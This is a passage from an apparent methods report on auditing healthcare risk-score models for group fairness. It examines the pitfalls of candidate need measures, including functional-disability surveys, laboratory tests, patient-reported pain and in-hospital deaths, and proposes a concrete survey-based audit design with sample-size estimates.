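A cleaner experiment would keep the need measure the same and train one model with the overlapping variable and another without it. Some of the fall in correlation would still come from losing real information about need, and a second, independent measure could show how much. In the earlier example with equal weights on two inputs, removing the overlapping input lowers its correlation with the score from 0.87 to 0.50, and the independent measure's correlation from 0.58 to 0.50. The loss of real information accounts for about 0.08 of the first fall,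 and shared error for the remaining 0.29.

In BRFSS, the substitute was an input to the model, but its correlation with the score was only 0.409, presumably because the model relied mostly on other variables. A low correlation therefore does not show that a need measure is independent, so an auditor has to check the list of inputs.

### Subtracting a count from a probability

The group need gap can compare quantities in different units. The score is a probability, while the need measure may be a count of illnesses that the auditor has rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The difference between them then depends on how the auditor rescales the count.

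In the synthetic data, the Charlson index averages 0.99 and has a maximum of 7, so dividing by the maximum gives an average need of 0.14. The model predicts an event that 30% of people have, so its average score should be close to 0.30, and the gap for the whole population is about +0.16. The published gaps are close to that figure for most groups.

| Group | Group need gap |
|---|---|
| Other | +0.22 |
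| White | +0.16 |
| Hispanic | +0.16 |
| Black | +0.15 |
| Asian | +0.12 |

All five are above the cutoff of 0.10, which would mean the model overestimates everyone's need. If the auditor instead converted the index to percentile ranks, which also run from 0 to 1, average need would be 0.50 and the gap for the whole population would be about −0.20. The same model would then seem to underestimate need, the error the researchers consider most dangerous.

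Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute the gaps to how their simulation distributed illness among the groups, not to discrimination by the model. That may explain why the gaps differ from one another, but all five are positive because of the choice of scale. Subtracting one group's gap from another's would remove the shared part, but the size of the remainder would still depend on the scale.

When the need measure is the training outcome, the units match. A calibrated model then has a gap near zero for every group, for the reasons given in the section on training outcomes, and all the synthetic groups were within the cutoff. But a tolerance of 0.10 is too wide for a rare outcome. In NHIS 2024 the prevalence is 7.5%, so if the model gave a score of zero to everyone in a group with that prevalence, the gap would be −0.075 and the group would pass. A perfect model would fail the correlation test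 with the same survey and need measure.

### The need measures that the researchers recommend

One of the recommended outside measures is future hospitalisation, meaning whether a person goes into hospital within a fixed period after the model scores them. This conflicts with the rule's condition against measures based on use of services. Someone who has trouble reaching care this year will probably have trouble next year too, so measuring hospitalisation after the score does not solve the problem. If the score decides who enters a programme that prevents hospital stays, high scorers who benefit from it will also appear to have needed it less.

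For the hospital diabetes records, the recommendation is circular. The model is trained to predict a return to hospital within 30 days, and future hospitalisation over that period is the same outcome. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe readmission as a contested measure because social circumstances, hospital practices and federal payment incentives all affect it. Those objections also apply to hospitalisation as a need measure.

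They also suggest deaths after discharge and nurses' ratings of urgency. The planned work on emergency records would use patients' triage ratings, although studies cited in *Fairness in Healthcare Processes* (Andreswari, 2026) suggest that social status, economic background, age and gender may influence triage decisions.

The researchers' most promising suggestion is a functional-disability score, recorded prospectively, which measures how much difficulty a person has with everyday activities such as walking or washing. It is not a record of services used, and an interviewer can collect it from someone who has no diagnosis. In some cases an auditor may not have to collect new data. The NHIS 2024 file contains 630 variables, and the heart disease model was built on 19 risk factors and health conditions, leaving hundreds of others to search for a need measure.

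## Functional-disability scores as an independent need measure

Functional disability is attractive as a need measure because an interviewer can learn that a woman has trouble climbing her own stairs even if no doctor has ever examined her. Bellibatlu and colleagues suggested this measure but did not try it. However, people with equally bad knees do not always give the same answers, and the programme may be meant for a different kind of need.

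### The main instruments

The oldest common scale covers activities of daily living (ADLs), the basic tasks of looking after one's body. Sidney Katz and colleagues published it in 1963 to measure the burden on carers in nursing facilities. In 1969, Lawton and Brody added instrumental activities of daily living (IADLs), the household tasks a person must do to live independently.

*Dimensionality and invariance of ADL, IADL, BI-M2/WG-SS, and GALI* (Coste, Pérès and colleagues, 2023) examined the ADL and IADL scales in French national surveys. The ADLs were bathing, dressing, eating, using the toilet, getting out of a bed or chair, and walking. The IADLs were shopping, light housework, heavy housework, cooking, handling money and using the telephone. Nearly every question had four possible answers, from no difficulty to being unable to do the task alone.

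The simplest score counts the activities a person has difficulty with, giving each the same weight. Mathews, Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Claims Data to Screen for Functional Limitations Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, instead weighted six activities of daily living and running errands by how strongly each predicted people's ratings of their own health on a scale from 0 to 100. Each step from no difficulty to difficulty to inability predicted a rating 13.9 points lower for walking, but only 3.3 points lower for using the toilet.

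The Washington Group on Disability Statistics, which the UN Statistical Commission set up in 2001, wrote a six-question Short Set for censuses that covers seeing, hearing, walking, remembering, self-care and communicating. *Measuring disability and monitoring the UN Convention* (Madans, Loeb and Altman, 2011) gives the questions, such as "Do you have difficulty walking or climbing steps?" The standard scoring rule, set out in *Harmonizing Disability Data To Improve Disability Research And Policy*, counts a person as disabled if they answer "a lot of difficulty" or "cannot do at all" to at least one question. *HIV/AIDS knowledge, attitudes and behaviour of persons with and without disabilities*, which used the Short Set in Uganda, notes that it does not cover psychological problems.

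The World Health Organization's WHODAS 2.0 is the broadest of the four. Its 36 questions cover cognition, mobility, self-care, getting along with people, household and work activities, and taking part in society. People rate how much difficulty they had over the past 30 days with tasks such as standing for half an hour, and the total usually runs from 0 to 100. A shorter version has 12 questions.

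*Measurement characteristics of WHODAS 2.0 and WHODAS-Child* (2026), a review of 143 studies, gives reliability figures for both versions. In *Cross-Cultural Measurement Invariance of a Measure of Disability*, Chan, Algood and colleagues (2021) report a reliability figure for five yes/no questions put to Californians aged 65 and over. They call these questions a Washington Group measure, although the questions differ from those in the Washington Group's Short Set.

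| Instrument | Reliability | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| ADLs, six questions | 0.83 | How well answers separate people by level of disability |
| IADLs, six questions | 0.87 | Same |
| Washington Group questions, three surveys | 0.34 to 0.60 | Same |
| Five yes/no questions, California | 0.58 | How closely the answers agree with one another |
| WHODAS 2.0, 36 questions | 0.89 (median) | Agreement when the same people answer twice |
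| WHODAS 2.0, 12 questions | 0.93 (median) | Same |

The three types of figure are only roughly comparable. The values for the Washington Group questions are low partly because the list is meant to be short and to cover both eyesight and walking, so the answers will not agree closely. WHODAS figures also vary with the patients. *Psychometric properties of the Polish version of the 36-item WHODAS 2.0* found a repeat reliability of 0.98 among people with arthritis of the hip or knee, and a person's total had to change by about 6.5 points to exceed measurement noise. *The 12-item Self-Report World Health Organization Disability Assessment Schedule (WHODAS) 2.0* found 0.83 among 25 people with severe health anxiety who filled in the short version online.

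### Why a survey of function may escape circularity

A disability survey can draw its sample from everyone the model scores, including people with no claims. The model is not trained to predict their answers, and it uses those answers as inputs only if the developers include them. The survey therefore avoids the most obvious forms of all three routes to a circular audit.

Surveys of function also record a lot of difficulty that insurance claims miss. Mathews and colleagues linked survey answers from 57,544 people in Medicare to a year of their claims and trained a model to predict disability from the claims. On the previous year's survey, the model's typical error was 0.84 standard deviations, so it left about 70% of the variation in disability unexplained (0.84² = 0.71). Some of this unexplained variation is random error in the answers, but the rest is difficulty that the claims did not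 capture.

None of this shows that the survey meets the two conditions for an independent need measure. Its errors must be unrelated to the model's score among people with the same need, and equally needy people must have the same average survey result in every group.

### Group differences in how people answer

The second condition fails if two people with the same disability answer differently because they belong to different groups. Researchers test for this *differential item functioning*, or item bias, by checking whether, among people with the same overall level of disability, one group is more likely than another to report difficulty with a particular task.

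Coste and colleagues found such bias in five of the six IADLs and in most of the Washington Group questions in at least one survey. Women reported difficulty with housework and shopping at lower levels of overall disability than men did, while men reported difficulty with cooking at lower levels than women did. The odds that a woman had any limitation were 2.09 times a man's with the IADLs, 1.53 times with the ADLs and 1.24 times with the Short Set. An auditor comparing men and women would therefore find a much larger difference with the IADLs than with either of the other measures.

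Other biases ran in one direction. People who were older, less educated, in less skilled jobs or living alone reported limitations at lower levels of disability than others did. If such people are more common in the disadvantaged group, the audit will exaggerate that group's need. The earlier home-interview example assumed the opposite error, with group B understating its illness, so an auditor cannot know the direction of the error in advance.

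The ADLs are the safer choice because they showed no item bias. However, they did not fit a single scale of disability well, and Coste and colleagues warn that this makes the finding of no bias less reliable.

Biases in single questions can also cancel each other out. In *Measuring self-reported ability to perform activities of daily living*, which used 31 questions, men found weekly shopping relatively easier and women found light cleaning relatively easier. Calibrating the questions separately for men and women did not significantly change people's overall results.

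The best evidence on race comes from Chan and colleagues, who compared the structure of the answers across groups. They found the five questions equivalent between White and Black people and between Hispanic and Asian people. They did not test the other pairings, such as White and Hispanic people, because the earlier results differed too much.

All of these tests miss a difference in reporting that affects every question equally. Suppose disability runs from 0 to 10, and people in group A report difficulty with walking from level 3, shopping from level 4 and bathing from level 6. People in group B put up with more and report each difficulty one level later. Someone in group B at level 6.5 then gives the same answers as someone in group A at level 5.5. No single question looks out of line, but the survey understates group B's disability throughout.

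Only a measurement from outside the questionnaire can reveal such a shift. Louie and Ward (2010), in *Association of measured physical performance and demographic and health characteristics*, show how to look for one using a national survey of 5,396 people aged 60 and over. They compared reported difficulty getting out of a chair with a timed test of standing up repeatedly, then tested whether personal characteristics were associated with the answers among people with the same measured performance. They note that reported limitations are often only weakly associated with physical tests.

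### Housing, equipment and help from others

A woman with arthritis who lives up three flights of stairs and has to climb into a bath will report more difficulty than a woman with the same arthritis who has a ground-floor flat and a walk-in shower.

Disability questions can be worded to include or exclude the effect of equipment. The Short Set asks about difficulty seeing "even if wearing glasses", so someone who cannot afford glasses will report more difficulty than someone with the same uncorrected vision who can. *Racial Differences in Patient-Reported Post-Stroke Disability in Older Adults* instead used questions about doing tasks without special equipment. The odds of reporting that reaching overhead was very difficult or impossible were 0.39 times as high for White stroke survivors as for Black survivors. The wording rules out better equipment as the explanation, but the difference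 could still come from more severe strokes or different standards for what counts as difficult.

Housing and equipment affect survey scores, and whether that is an error depends on what the programme provides. If it supplies home adaptations, the woman on the third floor does have the greater need. If it treats arthritis, their needs are equal, and the survey overstates the need of whichever group has worse housing. Missing diagnoses, by contrast, cause need to be understated.

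Help from relatives can hide a person's difficulty with daily tasks. Chan and colleagues found more measurement error in the self-care and walking questions for Asian respondents, and suggest that this may be because families expect to help with washing and lifting. If a daughter always does her father's shopping, he may never find out that he could not do it alone.

Some definitions of need count difficulty with daily activities only when the person receives help. *Medicare Spending for Older Adults Who Need LTSS* defines a need for long-term care as getting help with at least two of five activities of daily living, having severe cognitive impairment or living in a nursing home. A person who struggles to wash and dress but has nobody to help does not meet the first criterion. An auditor should therefore count difficulty with these activities, whether or not the person gets help.

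### Proxy respondents and people who do not answer

Some people are too ill or confused to answer for themselves. *The Prevalence and Correlates of Disability in Singapore* excluded everyone who needed someone else to answer, and dropped the Short Set's question about communication for that reason. An audit that excluded these people would miss many of those in greatest need.

Accepting answers from relatives keeps these people in the audit but adds another source of error. *Does who responds matter?* (2025) reports that, in cognitive testing, people answering for themselves generally understood the Short Set as intended, although expectations of "normal" functioning vary between cultures. Relatives also have their own expectations, and may see only part of the person's day. In *Beyond Total Scores*, He, Hanfelt and Goldstein (2025) describe a test for bias in relatives' and other informants'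 ratings of 7,958 people with mild cognitive impairment. The test accounts for the person's age, sex, education and race, the informant's sex, and whether the two live together. An auditor would need to record the same details.

Non-response is probably a bigger problem. Only 28% of the people contacted for the 2024 Medicare survey used by Mathews and colleagues responded. Of the respondents in their disability analysis, 12.3% had Medicaid or a low-income subsidy, compared with 19.3% of everyone in traditional Medicare and 50.6% of people whose claims suggested a functional limitation. So the survey underrepresented the kind of people most likely to be disabled.

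A modest difference in survey response rates can hide most of a large gap in disability between groups. Suppose that, at a given score, 30% of people in group A and 40% of people in group B have difficulty with daily activities. If 20% of the people with difficulty in group B respond, and 30% of everyone else does, the survey will find difficulty among 30% of respondents in group A and about 31% in group B.

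| | Group A | Group B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with difficulty | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Respondents with difficulty | 30% | 31% | 1 point |

Weighting the respondents to match the population on age and income helps only if disabled people respond as often as others of the same age and income. Phoning and visiting a random sample of the people who did not answer would test this directly.

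### How circularity returns

Surveys are expensive, so an auditor may prefer a *claims-based frailty index*, which estimates how frail or dependent a person is from insurance records. The Faurot index, for example, predicts whether a person depends on others for ADLs. As *Longitudinal Changes in a Claims-Based Frailty Proxy Measure* explains, the index uses demographic information and the codes for diagnoses, procedures and medical equipment. A care-management model uses mostly the same records, so the index misses much of the same need that the model misses.

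Researchers have validated these indices, but validation does not remove the overlap. *Validation of the JEN frailty index in the National Long-Term Care Survey* tested the JEN Frailty Index, which is built from diagnoses, on more than 12,000 people in Medicare. With age and sex added, the index identified those dependent on others for several ADLs with an AUC of about 0.81. Other indices do less well against physical tests. *Comparative Performance of Four Claims-Based Frailty Measures* (Kim, Patorno and colleagues, 2019) used claims linked to the Health and Retirement Study, a national survey of older Americans, and found correlations with walking speed between −0.19 and −0.37, or between −0.17 and −0.33 after adjustment for age and sex. Even a more accurate index would be unsuitable for the audit if its remaining errors came from missing codes.

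Such a method can miss many people, as the model built by Mathews and colleagues shows. According to the survey, 80.4% of the people it classed as limited were limited, and 87.1% of those it classed as least limited were least limited. The model classed 12.4% of all traditional Medicare beneficiaries as limited. If those accuracy figures hold for all beneficiaries, then out of every 1,000 the model correctly identifies about 100 people with limitations and misses about 113. The researchers point out that the most impaired people may have poor access to care and therefore few claims. They recommend using the model only to choose whom to survey, and advise also surveying some of the people it does not flag.

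That model's most important input was the Hierarchical Condition Category (HCC) score, Medicare's diagnosis-based risk score. An auditor who used the model's predictions to check the HCC score would be comparing the score partly with itself, even though the need measure would be called "functional limitation".

Real assessments of function can also be circular if they cover only people already in care. *Analysis of Functional Recovery in Older Adults Discharged to Skilled Nursing Facilities* took ADL scores from American nursing facilities' and home-health agencies' assessments of their patients. These assessments are detailed, with one scale running from 0 to 28, but a disabled person who gets neither service has no score. Home visits by an insurer's nurses have a similar problem. *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score* (2025) notes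 that rural people are less likely to get them.

Finally, developers sometimes use disability as a model input because it predicts spending well. A survey answer used this way has the same faults as any other need measure that overlaps with the inputs, so the auditor would have to ask different questions or remove the answer from the model.

### Whether disability is the right construct

Functional disability is close to the need itself for some programmes, such as home help, rehabilitation and long-term care, which exist because people cannot manage everyday tasks. A disability survey is a good basis for auditing a model that allocates such services.

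The case for using disability scores is weaker for a programme that manages complicated illness. High blood pressure and early kidney disease can be dangerous long before they make it hard to walk or wash. Someone who lost a leg at 20 may have a high disability score for life, but the programme can't reverse that disability, and they may not need a nurse to coordinate their treatment. Asking when each difficulty began would at least separate recent decline from long-standing disability.

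A measure that leaves out part of need can also break the first condition for independence. Suppose two people need the programme equally, one because she can barely walk and the other because he has four badly controlled illnesses that cause no symptoms. He has more diagnoses and so a higher score, but a lower disability reading. The survey's errors then depend on the score, even among people with equal need. If the mix of these two kinds of need differs between the groups, the measured gap will be wrong even if everyone answers accurately.

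Functional-disability scores are also limited in practice because about 70% of respondents in the Medicare survey reported no difficulty with any of the seven activities. That share would be higher in a younger population. With 70% of people tied at zero, the need-score correlation cannot exceed about 0.81 for any model. The survey also cannot distinguish a healthy person from one with serious early disease.

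Disability reflects the combined effects of many illnesses, including undiagnosed ones, and it matters to patients whatever its cause. If groups with equal model scores differed in disability, that would therefore be good evidence that the model misses one important part of need. Finding no difference would not show that the model is fair for a programme that also treats symptomless disease.

### What surveys linked to claims have found

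People with functional limitations cost Medicare more than their diagnoses predict. In *Association between Patient Cognitive and Functional Status and Medicare Total Annual Cost*, Johnston, Wen and colleagues (2018) used the Medicare Current Beneficiary Survey, which records how people function and what Medicare spends on them. Average annual spending across 30,058 people between 2006 and 2013 was $9,117, and for people who had difficulty with at least three activities of daily living it was $19,113. After adjustment for their illnesses, these people still cost $3,121 more than others. A score based on diagnoses would therefore tend to underestimate their spending, even if everyone had equal access to care.

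*Effects of Functional Impairments and Frailty* (2025) supports this with different surveys. After adjustment for age, race, region and chronic conditions, cognitive impairment added $6,882 a year to women's costs and $7,276 to men's. Functional impairments and frailty accounted for most of the extra cost. But one of the frailty measures came from claims, so surveyed function does not account for all of that share.

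There is little evidence on differences between groups at equal scores. Johnston and colleagues compared safety-net clinics, which serve many people on low incomes, with other clinics. The safety-net clinics' patients cost more relative to the spending that Medicare's formula predicted. Adding cognition, depression, function and local conditions to the formula reduced this difference by 52%. This suggests that patients of safety-net clinics have more disability than other patients with the same predicted cost. But the researchers added all these factors together, so function's share of the reduction is unknown. They also compared clinics, not rich and poor patients.

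Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, came closer to a fairness audit. They used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), a national survey that interviews the same people five times over two years. They trained a model on one cohort to predict who would be in the top tenth of spending in the second year. They then applied it to the next cohort and compared the Black and White people it ranked in the top tenth.

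| People in the model's top tenth | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each group selected | 10.7% | 6.8% |
| Average number of chronic conditions | 4.89 | 5.18 |
| Average rating of own physical health (5 is worst) | 3.55 | 3.90 |
| Visited an emergency department the next year | 28.6% | 39.9% |

Black people in the top tenth were sicker by every measure in the table. But the model's inputs included the condition count, the health rating, and limitations in thinking, hearing and vision, so disability could not have served as an independent check either. The comparison also covers everyone in the top tenth, and the two groups' average scores within it may have differed.

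No published fairness audit appears to have used functional disability as its need measure. The existing studies link function to claims or costs, or test disability questions across groups, but none compares disability between two groups at the same model score.

### A feasible audit

An auditor could run one with the following steps.

1. **Fix the score.** Calculate everyone's score from year-one records and do not change the model afterwards. Confirm that no answers from a disability survey are among the inputs. Claims for wheelchairs can stay, because the interview does not draw on them.
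2. **Choose the sample and the measure.** Draw it from everyone the model scored, with extra people from near the enrolment cut-off. Decide in advance which questions to use and how large a gap would matter. The ADLs are a good core because they had the least item bias, and WHODAS 2.0 adds the detail that a list of basic tasks lacks.
3. **Interview people early in year two.** Interviewers should not know the scores. They should record whether a proxy answered, what equipment and help the person has, and when each difficulty began. The auditor should report separately how many people in each group died or became impossible to interview after the score was fixed, because dropping them could hide a gap.
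4. **Compare the groups at equal scores.** Calculate the within-score gap at the cut-off and in bands on either side, with confidence intervals. If the programme has already started, repeat the comparison among people who have not enrolled.
5. **Measure reliability.** Interview a random subset again about two weeks later, with a different interviewer, and calculate reliability for each group. Use it to correct the need-score correlation. The gap in raw points needs no correction.
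6. **Test for bias in the answers.** Check each question for item bias, and repeat the comparison without any that fail. Give a subset of each group timed walking and chair-standing tests, and check whether people with equal results report equal difficulty.
7. **Follow up non-respondents.** Visit or telephone a random sample of them, and recalculate the gap with their answers.

The auditor also needs to interview enough people, usually enough for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level. For two groups of equal size, this requires about 15.7/d² completed interviews in each group, where d is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the disability score among people with similar model scores.

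| Gap to detect (standard deviations) | Interviews per group | Invitations per group at a 28% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 625 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 5,600 |

Random error in the answers increases the number of interviews needed. Without it, detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations in actual disability takes 393 interviews per group. Dividing that number by the measure's reliability gives about 440 per group at a reliability of 0.89, and about 680 at 0.58. The real requirement will be somewhat higher, because people with similar scores differ less in actual disability than the whole population does, which usually makes reliability lower among them.

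Suppose that a fifth of high scorers in the health system with 100,000 patients and 3,000 places belong to group B. The 2,000 patients between the 96th and 98th percentiles would include 400 from group B. At a 28% response rate, 112 patients from group B and 448 from group A would respond, so the auditor could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. If 30% of these patients had difficulty with daily activities, a gap of that size would be about 14 percentage points. Using the whole top tenth of scores would reduce the detectable gap to 0.13 standard deviations, but it would average over many people well away from the cut-off.

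Medicare already has most of the data needed to try the method. Its HCC score predicts costs from age, sex and diagnosis codes, and in 2024 it helped set payments for at least 65 million Americans, according to *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026). Mathews and colleagues used a survey conducted between January and March 2024, so an auditor could compare its answers with scores based on diagnoses from 2023. Because the HCC score is used to set payments, the comparison could show whether Medicare's formula predicts the same costs for one group as for a less disabled group, but not whether a programme had turned people away.

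Among the 57,544 people with linked records, the same two-percentile band would contain about 1,150. If a tenth of the people in that band belonged to group B, the detectable gap would again be close to 0.3 standard deviations. Fewer than 2% of the 2024 respondents had been in the previous year's sample, so each year adds almost entirely new people. Combining four years would therefore halve the detectable gap.

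## Laboratory values, symptoms, deaths and triage ratings as need measures

A disability survey misses illnesses that do not yet make daily life difficult, and interviews are expensive. The main alternatives are laboratory values, reported symptoms, deaths and triage ratings, some of which hospitals already hold. Each must meet the same two conditions for independence as a disability score.

### Blood tests for a whole survey sample

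Diabetes is the clearest case because the American examination survey NHANES records it through both interviews and blood tests. Interviewers ask people whether a doctor or other health professional has ever told them they have diabetes, and staff take blood samples in mobile examination centres. Gwira and colleagues count a person as undiagnosed if they answer no but have a fasting glucose of at least 126 mg/dL or an HbA1c of at least 6.5%.

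The gap between the answers and the blood results depends on which groups an auditor compares. These figures cover August 2021 to August 2023, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Adults | All diabetes | Undiagnosed diabetes | Share of cases undiagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–39 | 3.6% | 1.3% | 36% |
| Aged 60 and over | 27.3% | 6.8% | 25% |
| Normal weight or underweight | 6.8% | 1.6% | 24% |
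| With obesity | 24.2% | 7.9% | 33% |

An audit based on diagnoses would miss a larger share of diabetes cases in younger adults and in people with obesity. Undiagnosed diabetes differed by race and ethnicity in the 2011–2016 surveys, affecting 3.9% of White adults, 5.2% of Black adults, and 7.5% of both Hispanic and Asian adults. It did not differ significantly by education.

Blood tests from about 18,000 survey participants aged 18 to 70 showed that the diabetes model of Chohlas-Wood and colleagues gave some people risk scores that were too low. Screening is worthwhile for people whose risk is above about 1.5%, so people whose scores are too low can miss a test that would have helped them.

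The researchers counted past diagnoses as well as blood results, which makes sense because treatment lowers blood sugar. In *Diabetes prevalence and management patterns in US adults, 2001–2023*, a quarter of people with diagnosed diabetes had an HbA1c of 6.3% or less, which is below the diagnostic cutoff. An auditor who used HbA1c alone would class them as healthy, and would underestimate diabetes most in the group with the best treatment. Adding diagnoses fixes this but reintroduces a little of the access problem, because someone whose readings hover around the cutoff counts as diabetic if a doctor caught a high reading years ago, and may not otherwise.

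Measured need also depends on which test is used. *The Role of Hemoglobin A1C in Diabetes Screening and Diabetic Retinopathy* examined 10,416 adults with no history of diabetes. Glucose tests put 5.70% of them in the diabetic range, but HbA1c put only 1.75% there and missed more than 70% of the people the glucose tests identified. An auditor who relies on one test needs evidence that it misses the same share of cases in every group.

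A blood test can also overlap with the model, either as its training outcome or as an input. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026) defined diabetes by HbA1c and removed HbA1c from the inputs to prevent leakage. Fasting glucose was then the model's strongest predictor. An auditor who measured need by either test would be checking the model against its training outcome (HbA1c) or its most influential input (fasting glucose). Bellibatlu and colleagues used HbA1c as a need measure for a model that already had it as an input.

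Even in the survey's 2001–2023 data, about half of the adults had no fasting glucose result, largely because the survey measures it only in a subsample. The researchers used statistical weights to make up for this. The survey also leaves out people in institutions such as nursing homes.

The greater obstacle is that survey participants are not the hospital's patients. The diabetes model used only age, body mass index and race or ethnicity, which the survey records, but a care-management score requires insurance claims, which it does not. To audit such a score, a health system would have to link survey participants to their claims or invite a random sample of its own patients, including those who never visit, for blood tests.

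### Tests ordered in ordinary care

Hospitals already have many laboratory results, but only for patients whose doctors ordered a test. This is the weakness of the blood tests in the care-management study. An auditor has to decide how to treat untested patients in the analysis, and the two easy choices can give opposite answers.

In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people with the same score, and 100 in each group have a serious infection. Doctors test group B less often than group A and wait for clearer signs of illness.

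| | Group A | Group B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 400 | 200 | |
| Infected people tested | 80 | 60 | |
| True infection rate | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Rate if untested people count as healthy | 8% | 6% | −2 points |
| Rate among tested people only | 20% | 30% | +10 points |

Counting untested people as healthy makes group B look less needy than it is. Leaving them out makes it look far needier.

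Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared laboratory testing of Black and White patients across 336,824 emergency department visits at a Boston hospital and 541,310 at one in Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count, one of the most common tests.

White patients were about nine years older, which could explain much of that. The researchers therefore paired Black and White patients of the same age and sex who had the same complaint and triage rating. These are the Boston results for the paired patients.

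| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The Michigan results were similar. The differences are small and do not all go the same way, so an auditor cannot assume that routine tests always understate Black patients' illness. Black patients have 8% fewer blood cultures, which test for infection in the bloodstream. If untested patients count as uninfected and the test is equally likely to be positive in both groups, the recorded infection rate will therefore be about 8% lower for Black patients.

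The paired comparison covers only visits with an exact match, which in Boston were 51.0% of Black patients' visits and 19.3% of White patients' visits. Chang and colleagues could not tell why doctors ordered the tests. A fairness audit would compare patients with the same model score, not the same complaint and triage rating, so the relevant difference in testing could be larger or smaller than either set of figures.

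Testing everyone does not help if the device is less accurate for one group. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen from light that passes through a finger. These devices tend to read too high on people with darker skin, who then look healthier than lighter-skinned people with the same true oxygen level. If the model also uses oximeter readings as an input, its score and the need measure are inaccurate for the same patients.

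### Patient-reported symptoms

Patients report their own symptoms, so a study can collect this information from people without a diagnosis. Pierson and colleagues (2021) used reports of knee pain to examine how radiologists grade arthritis. Black patients tend to report more knee pain than White patients whose X-rays get the same grade. Either the grades miss damage in Black patients' knees, or the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress. Physiotherapy or surgery may help in the first case, and social and psychological support in the second.

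The data covered 4,172 Americans aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They had X-rays at up to five visits over four years and filled in a questionnaire that gives each knee a pain score from 0 to 100. Radiologists graded the X-rays from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed in the 1950s from research on White British people.

Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 of the patients to predict the pain score from the X-ray alone. They tested it on the other 1,295 patients. On average, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The researchers calculated how much of that difference remained among knees with the same grade from a radiologist, and how much remained among knees with the same prediction from the network.

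| Comparison of Black and other patients | Difference in pain | Share of racial gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| All knees | 10.6 points | |
| Same radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% (interval 3% to 16%) |
| Same network prediction | 6.1 points | 43% (interval 33% to 56%) |

The second row is a need-based audit of the radiologists' grades, with the grade as the score and pain as the need measure. It is not circular, because the grade describes what a radiologist sees in the image and was not fitted to pain reports. The within-score gap of 9.7 points is more than half a standard deviation. This is strong evidence that equal grades do not mean equal pain, but it does not show where the extra pain comes from.

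Unlike the other rows, the third row makes a circular comparison, because pain was also the network's training outcome. The result is still informative because the network's only input was X-rays, so it must have closed the gap using something visible in them.

The network may be detecting something other than damage to the knee. Research has found that chest X-rays contain information about a patient's race. If knee X-rays do too, the network could have learned to recognise Black patients and predict more pain for them. But race cannot be the whole explanation, because Pierson and colleagues found that the network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades did even within racial groups.

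They also retrained the network without any Black patients. This version could not have learned a link between being Black and reporting more pain, but it still explained about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grades did. Networks trained on equally large but racially mixed sets explained 4.9 times as much as the grades, on average. The researchers plausibly attribute the improvement to training on a wider variety of knees, but recognising race could account for some of it, so the figure of a fifth is better supported.

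A further check did not depend on pain reports. Among people with the same grade at the start, those for whom the network predicted more pain had worse grades later. The effect was small, at 0.07 standard deviations for each standard deviation of predicted pain, but it suggests that the network had found real disease.

The choice of measure could affect who gets treatment. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that offers knee replacement to people with both severe pain and severe arthritis. Replacing the radiologists' grade with the network's prediction raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide.

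Symptom reports have much the same strengths and weaknesses as disability scores in a fairness audit, including the risk that groups describe the same pain differently. Auditors cannot use X-rays to tell which group is exaggerating or understating its pain, because many people with damaged knees feel little pain and many with clear X-rays feel a lot. Whether pain caused by stress counts as need depends on what the programme offers. The reports should come directly from patients, since earlier research cited in the knee study found racial and socioeconomic biases in how observers judge others' pain.

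### Deaths

A clinic can overlook diabetes for years, but hardly anyone misrecords a death. That makes mortality attractive when an auditor distrusts every other record.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, trained models to recognise X-rays with no sign of disease, which the dataset labels "No Finding". A computer program had produced the labels by applying rules to the text of radiologists' reports. A radiologist on the team read 1,200 of the reports that the program had labelled "No Finding" and found that only 64.1% of the labels were right. The labels' accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was worst for patients over 80.

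The researchers then looked for outcomes that should follow from a clear X-ray but did not depend on the labels. They linked X-rays taken during hospital stays to the patients' records and chose three outcomes: leaving hospital alive, a total stay of less than ten days, and a stay of less than seven days after the X-ray. Among patients with the same predicted chance of a clear X-ray, they compared how often each outcome occurred in different groups.

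| Outcome used to check the model | Differences between groups at the same prediction |
|---|---|
| "No Finding" label | None significant |
| Death in hospital | Higher for patients of "Other" ethnicity; some differences by age |
| Length of stay | Longer for patients of "Other" ethnicity; large differences by age |

The first row compares the model with its training outcome, so the lack of a difference there is expected. The other two rows show that the choice of measure can change the result, but they are weak evidence that the model is unfair. The test assumes, as Zhang and colleagues state, that patients with the same true chance of a clear X-ray have the same chance of each outcome in every group. This assumption is false for age. An 85-year-old with clear lungs is more likely to die in hospital than a 30-year-old with clear lungs, because people die of many things that a chest X-ray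 does not show.

The assumption is more reasonable for ethnicity, but "Other" is hard to interpret. If it includes patients who arrived too ill to be asked their ethnicity, its death rate would be higher for that reason. Length of stay has further problems because it depends on how a hospital organises care and whether a patient has somewhere to go. Even death in hospital is a less clear measure than death, because a patient who goes home to die counts as a survivor.

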